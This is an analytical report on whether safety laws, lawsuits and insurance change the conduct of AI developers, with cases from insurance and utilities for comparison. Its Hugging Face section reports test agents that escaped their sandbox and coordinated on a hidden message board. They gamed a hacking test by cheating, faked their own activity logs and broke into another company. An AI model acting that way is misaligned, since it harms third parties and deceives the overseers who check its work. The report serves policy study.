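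Insurers have good reason to avoid covering events that can hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a claim. If the claims are nearly independent, like leaks from separate fuel tanks, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130. But if one piece of malware can hit every client at once, the insurer may see no claims for decades and then 10,000 in a week.

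The exclusions give insurers less reason to prevent the largest attacks. Insurers may still require precautions that help, since an offline backup is as useful against NotPetya as against an ordinary criminal attack. A client that knows it is uninsured for a state attack also has more reason to prepare for one, at least up to the value of its own assets. Neither effect gives the vendor whose update carried the malware more reason to prevent such an attack.

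It is unclear whether cyber insurers make their clients safer, even against ordinary attacks. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers based the price on a client's security practices, but many charged a flat rate or based the price mainly on the client's size and industry, much as Michigan's old fund ignored the condition of a tank.

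After ransomware losses rose in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised prices steeply and often refused to cover companies without multi-factor login. This probably led many companies to adopt it, but no study as good as the one on fuel tanks has measured the effect on break-ins. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies with multi-factor login had clearly fewer incidents only if they used it for all their important systems.

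Questionnaires are also easy to answer incorrectly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a client's policy, alleging that the client had falsely claimed to use multi-factor login throughout its network. Travelers discovered the problem only after the client suffered a ransomware attack.

### What made firms act before a disaster

Firms acted early when somebody else could withhold a licence or insurance they needed that year. A Texas producer without a bond lost its licence, and a Michigan station with a rusting tank faced a high premium or no cover. In both cases the firm had to satisfy an insurer that would lose money if it judged the risk badly. The precautions were also fairly easy to check, and accidents were frequent enough for the insurer to know which precautions worked.

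Firms seem to respond more to a certain cost in this year's budget than to a ruinous one that may never come. PG&E risked its whole value and still neglected its tower, while small tank owners responded to a difference of a few hundred dollars a year. This fits the manager's incentives in the worked example and suggests that raising the maximum penalty is a poor way to make firms prepare.

Nuclear operators, tanker owners and PG&E made their largest changes only after an accident. The nuclear industry was lucky that its warning, Three Mile Island, frightened every operator while doing the public little measurable harm. PG&E's earlier warnings, including the San Diego fires and a deadly 2015 fire from its own lines, were not enough to prompt changes on that scale. The difference may be that nuclear operators expected another company's accident to threaten their own plants, whereas one utility's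 fire did not put its neighbour out of business.

All the measured successes involve accidents that private insurers were willing to cover. Insurers cover a nuclear site only up to $500 million and exclude the worst cyberattacks, so someone else has to check firms' precautions against the rarest disasters. Peer inspection is the best-developed example, but it depends on operators fearing one another's accidents and on a regulator that can shut down a plant.

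## Have safety laws changed what AI developers do?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law aimed at catastrophes caused by AI. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and in August 2026 the European Union began enforcing its own rules for the most advanced models. These laws rely mostly on disclosure and on safety plans that developers write themselves, so they are closer to Britain's rules for connected devices than to the approval that a car or a heart monitor needs before sale.

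### What the laws require

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must:

- publish a safety framework, which describes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them, and then follow it
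- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks

Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill set no specific standards for these plans. A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

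SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. An attack as costly as NotPetya would therefore probably not count if human hackers directed the model throughout.

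The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Severe harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much the same | Much the same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no set number |
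| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Not required, but the regulator can test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

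New York has also given a new office in its financial regulator the power to write more detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The European duties cover more kinds of harm than the American laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, which the American laws also cover, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers must assess these risks, test their models against attack, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

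American lawmakers considered stricter rules and mostly dropped them. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

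Illinois is the exception because, from 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). But developers will still hire their own auditors, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

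### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The largest first fine that any of the three states can impose is $1 million, which is about 0.006 percent of that revenue, or eight minutes' worth.

A fine that small gives a developer little reason, by itself, to take costly precautions. Suppose a safety measure delays a new model by a week, and the model would have added 1 percent to Anthropic's revenue. The delay would cost about $13 million, far more than the fine, even if the state were certain to impose it. But a developer could face several fines if it broke the law in several ways, and it might lose customers if officials found that it had lied about safety.

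The maximum European fine is much larger, at 3 percent of a year's turnover, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A 1 percent chance of that fine would have an expected cost of $20 million, more than the $13 million that the week's delay would cost.

However, the Act bases the fine on revenue from the previous financial year, which matters for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that was typical of the year, the maximum EU fine in 2026 would be about $170 million. According to The Next Web, the EU can also restrict a model's sale, which would put far more revenue at risk than the fine.

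### Washington and the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, the National Law Review reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. However, the United States still had no comprehensive AI law after the hacks of summer 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

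The threat of an override may still have influenced developers, because a company that expects Congress to replace the state laws has less reason to build expensive systems to comply with them. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

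The federal government has used a much stronger power than any in the state laws. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of a powerful hacking-capable model with added safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under export controls, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The order stopped sales at once, which no American AI safety law has done, though Anthropic now sells a newer version of Fable. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

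### What developers already did without a law

Safety frameworks are older than the laws that require them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. SB 53 notes that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent.

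Developers have also held back models without being ordered to. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The model could write working attacks for less than $50 each.

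SB 53 was in force by then, but it doesn't specify when a developer must restrict a model. Under the law, Anthropic could have released Mythos to everyone with a report on the risks, as long as the release didn't breach the company's own framework. Anthropic's choice is therefore weak evidence that the law changes what developers do, and somewhat better evidence that at least one developer will give up sales when it considers a danger serious and near.

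### Fuller frameworks and weaker promises

The laws seem to have improved the safety frameworks that developers publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic now has a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", dated February 2026, whose title suggests that the company wrote it with the laws in mind.

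The timing of developers' changes doesn't always fit SB 53 as the cause. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the law, that it was adding manipulation, models that work against their developers, and risks from internal use to its framework. SB 53 does require a plan for internal use, but the EU's rules, which include manipulation, are at least as likely a cause of these additions.

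Although the documents are fuller, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if a model comes close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reports on the index, notes that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative.

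Laws like SB 53 could make the problem worse, although competition is the obvious explanation for it. A developer that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, or promise it vaguely. The index's reviewers complain that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. There is no evidence so far that fear of the law caused any of this, and the fines are too small to explain much. Larger fines for breaking a self-written plan would make vague plans more attractive, unless the law also set minimum standards.

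### Scores before and after SB 53

The Future of Life Institute has graded developers twice around the time SB 53 took effect. It published one edition of the index in December 2025, a month before the law came into force, as Cumming (2025) announced. The next edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of outside experts awarded these overall grades:

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
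|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

Of the eight developers, only Meta improved, and four got worse. OpenAI's fall was minor, because its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Two of the five American developers got worse, compared with two of the three Chinese ones, which have less reason to worry about Californian law, but there are too few companies for that difference to mean much.

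These grades are a poor test of the law's effect. The experts choose their own weights, and the second edition added measures for safety incidents and military use. Reviewers may also expect more of developers as models become more capable, so a company could do more and still get a lower grade. Still, the index shows no sign of a large improvement.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers reveal about their models, is more useful as a baseline. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, partly because the researchers made the criteria stricter. Both scores are from before SB 53 took effect, so a later edition with the same criteria could show whether disclosure has recovered.

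There appears to be no public data on developers' safety budgets, safety staff or computing time for safety work that would allow a comparison before and after any of these laws. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish these figures, although they would show more about investment than a longer framework would. The large sums that companies announce are hard to interpret. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its charitable foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI risks as one core area. That money goes to outside work, including health, and doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

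Even with good figures, researchers would struggle to find a comparison group, because the same few companies fall under the Californian, New York, Illinois and European rules. A developer that improves its testing will also normally do so for every customer.

### The first alleged violation

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required for such a model.

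These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI said they were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the rule's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

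California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no known fine. The case still shows how SB 53 can help. Before 2026, a developer that broke its voluntary framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now an outside group can ask the state to enforce the framework. But the group in this case had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

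### A hack that the law did not cover

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

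Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI realised that its own tests had caused it. About 1,200 agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) had found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The one remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

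The law excludes only tests designed to provoke this kind of deception. KQED reports that the exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents faked some of their own activity logs, which looks like deception. The state may have decided that the risk of a catastrophe had not risen enough, but it doesn't explain the decision in its published comments.

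The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not apply to an incident that falls outside the definition. SB 53's reports are confidential. California has to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027, so there is no public count yet of the incidents developers have reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

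Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public. Developers therefore voluntarily disclosed several incidents that SB 53 did not require them to report, but their disclosures were incomplete.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, until it had better security. It said the new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and had caused great cost and delays to its research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It is also rewriting its safety rules because of the attack (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

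Like CrowdStrike after its faulty update, OpenAI took these precautions only after an accident had made the danger obvious. The law probably mattered less than the accident, though their effects are hard to separate. The EU gained its power to fine developers on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. The state sued in November.

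In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wants the law to require monitoring for dangerous behaviour while developers train and test models, and better security throughout. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. Both could well be true. A company that has already paid for monitoring loses little if its rivals must pay for it too, which is one reason a mandate can work when a voluntary pledge doesn't.

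### Europe's first cases

The European Commission began talks with OpenAI and Anthropic in July, before its enforcement powers took effect (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

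The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) points out that this exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The developer didn't intend a real-world test, but the model attacked real systems.

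Supporters of enforcement argue that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks properly, even if they began as internal research. OpenAI would also find it harder to claim that the exemption covered GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the market in Europe. KQED's wording suggests that it was, since it lists GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" among those that attacked Hugging Face.

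If European law exempts testing before release, a developer could run its most dangerous models with their safeguards off and still comply, as long as it met every duty that applies after release. If the law covers testing, the Commission has a reason to examine how developers contain their models before anyone outside the company can use them.

### What outside evaluators are told

Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, Mission Local reports. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI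 had taken proper care.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

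The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how the researcher had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the researcher's job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, including details that could help attackers. But outside evaluators often need employees to tell them what to look for, and employees will be less willing to help if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

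SB 53 offers little protection here. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The rules protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem. They don't mention private evaluators, so an employee who gave METR the same information would probably have to rely on other laws.

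The European regulator has more power over developers than METR does. It can fine a developer just for refusing its requests, misleading it or blocking a test, a lawyer told The Next Web. Anthropic agreed to give the EU access to Mythos in June 2026, after months of requests and two months before those powers took effect.

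## Have lawsuits and insurers changed what AI developers do?

Families began suing AI developers in 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect. Most of the early cases concerned people who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Such deaths are among the easiest AI harms to bring to court, because the victim is known and the company usually has a record of the conversations. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

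Dangerous conversations are also common enough to measure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, showed clear signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A developer can test its model on conversations like these and soon see whether a change helps.

### The suits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case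 and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms.

The first such suit against OpenAI came on 26 August 2025, from the parents of Adam Raine, who had died that April at 16. Both companies announced changes soon after families sued them, but other pressures often arrived at about the same time:

| Date | Outside pressure | What the company announced |
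|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI: crisis-line messages, a reminder after an hour's use, changes to its models for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI: a separate model for teenagers, and parental controls to follow |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI: plans for parental controls, which it released on 29 September |
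| September 2025 | Two attorneys general warn OpenAI, the FTC opens an inquiry into seven companies, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI: a system to estimate users' ages, with stricter rules for minors |
| 28–29 October 2025 | Senators propose a ban on companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI: an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |

OpenAI began to introduce its age estimates in January 2026 and added a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens that August.

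### Did the lawsuits cause these changes?

The timing is good evidence that the lawsuits mattered. OpenAI still had no parental controls when the Raines sued it, ten months after Garcia's case against another company became public. It announced them that day. But it had introduced reminders to take a break three weeks before the Raines' suit, so not every change fits this pattern.

The lawsuits explain Character.AI's most expensive step less well. It ended open-ended chat for minors, who held about a tenth of its American accounts, a year after Garcia sued and the day after the senators proposed their ban. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but this is weak evidence because a company being sued has a motive not to credit the people suing it. However, Meta also restricted its chatbots for teenagers in 2025, after Reuters published the company's internal rules and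 senators demanded answers. There was no well-known suit over a teenager's death involving Meta's chatbots at the time, so publicity and political pressure can evidently produce similar changes without such a suit.

New laws probably explain less of the early changes. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025) describes a bill before California's legislature in September 2025 that called unprotected companion chatbots for children a "reckless social experiment". The governor vetoed that bill but signed a milder one, SB 243, which has required break reminders for minors since January 2026 and lets injured users sue. OpenAI had break reminders and parental controls before he signed it.

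The warning from the attorneys general may have influenced OpenAI more than any claim for damages. Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company when they told its board that the deaths were "unacceptable" (MLex (2025)). OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money, and the two officials could have gone to court to stop it. They let it go ahead that October after OpenAI made several commitments, including one that gave a board safety committee the power to halt a model's release. That commitment covers disasters as well as everyday harm. OpenAI made it because the officials could block the restructuring, much as Texas could withhold an oil producer's licence.

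No court had ordered either company to pay damages when the companies made these changes. The lawsuits seem to have worked largely through publicity, since the complaints put long extracts from the victims' conversations on the public record, where journalists and senators used them. The effects of liability and publicity are therefore hard to separate, and in this case it may not make sense to try.

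The changes have not necessarily made teenagers safer. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI released its parental controls. His father says the family never worried about the technology, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Parental controls do little for a child whose parents see no reason to turn them on. States suing OpenAI also say that some of its safeguards are easy to get around.

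### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By 1 December there were 33. The San Francisco Focal reports that the families mostly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict product liability wouldn't apply. If the court agrees, the families will have to prove that the company was careless. The EU's new product liability directive avoids this dispute by treating software as a product.

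Other cases concern people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). That month, seven families sued over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued in September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

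Such cases matter for larger disasters because they test what a developer owes to strangers. OpenAI, sued over another shooting, at Florida State University, argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts accept that argument even where a company's staff had flagged the account, developers will have a reason not to look closely at how people use their models. If courts reject it, developers may report many harmless users to the police. The rulings will influence how much developers spend on detecting misuse, which is also a main safeguard against someone trying to build a weapon.

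States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They are following a strategy that worked against Meta, which agreed in August to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

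### A developer that went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Small developers can apparently become unable to pay court judgments long before they cause anything like a catastrophe. The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders and could certainly pay, but later victims may have no such defendant to sue.

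Character.AI's bankruptcy has put its earlier safety changes in doubt. Forty attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). A court order or statute would have bound the company more firmly than the changes it announced under pressure.

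Character.AI also planned to auction its platform on 1 December, along with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to registered minors, and the terms did not require the buyer to protect the data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The chat archive helped families prove their cases, but it is also one of the few assets a bankrupt chatbot company can sell. By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale of the chats.

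### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a better test of how the law deals with larger dangers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research learned from about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them from 7 to 13 July.

It began on 8 July, when one agent concluded that it could not solve its task in the hacking test without cheating and set up the shared message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and they soon found a cheat that worked on the whole test.

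The agents then worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious. They spent several days looking for ways to make the results seem legitimate, including tampering with records. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's own actions, though the ones the investigators saw were easy to notice. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. One agent found login details for the platform and worked out how to extract data, and hundreds of others joined in. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. At least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious.

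The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, which may help explain why California did not treat the incident as reportable under SB 53's rule on deception. This is not very reassuring, because an agent that breaks into another company to improve its test score can do plenty of damage without intending to mislead its developers.

An internal model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 percent. The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI but had a total of only six days at its offices, according to beSpacific's 2026 repost of the report's opening. They relied on data that OpenAI supplied.

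Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models or applications. An ordinary claim for damages would therefore probably be small. The danger was that the same agents might have harmed a hospital or a power company, and nobody can collect damages for harm that did not happen.

### California's lawsuit

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, tries to avoid this problem with two theories that don't depend on a victim's losses. The first relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI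 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

The other theory is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. A judge who finds a nuisance can order a company to remove the danger, not just to pay for past harm. California courts have applied the doctrine to lead paint, and in 2019 three companies that had promoted the paint agreed to pay $305 million towards removing it from homes. Other courts are more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids because it thought the doctrine should not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI can also argue that a test inside its own company did not interfere with any public right. California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

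The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from those practices. It also wants $2,500 per violation from both OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. How the court counts violations could matter more than that amount. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the total penalty would be $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading marketing messages. OpenAI has sent far more messages to the public than Johnson & Johnson did to doctors and patients.

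OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It also points to its published technical reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

By 26 August, before the suit, OpenAI had said it was isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta announced his investigation only in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. There is no public sign yet that OpenAI has changed anything because of the suit, which is less than three weeks old.

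OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, according to the company's later account. Before July, no outsider could sue over this, because none knew about it and there was no victim. The company made its costly changes only after another firm was hacked. So far, AI developers have responded quickly to lawsuits and publicity about harm that has happened, while warnings that stayed inside the company seem to have had much less effect.

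Some states are trying to address risks further in the future. Iowa's suit has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would effectively require a judge to approve models before they are sold. Judges have few experts of their own, and there is no agreed test for alignment, so a court would probably prefer narrower orders on monitoring and containment.

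### Insurers step back

Insurers could in principle press developers to act before a disaster, as they did with fuel tank owners in Michigan. So far, many have tried to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to the general liability policies most businesses buy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply them.

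The largest developers can buy only limited cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the paper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53, a sixtieth of what Meta agreed to pay, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money for future claims. That would help victims get paid, but it would not give any outsider a reason to check the company's precautions.

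Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could survive a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford thousands of claims at once from one developer's mistake. Cyber insurers faced the same problem after NotPetya. The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because so many businesses build their products on a few models.

Specialist insurers look at safety. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It tests a client's system first, and the policy pays if performance later falls well below the tested level. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against a standard it helped write and offers insurance alongside the audit. But other insurers often bear the losses on the policies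 these start-ups arrange, so the start-ups have less reason to be strict than an insurer that bears the losses itself.

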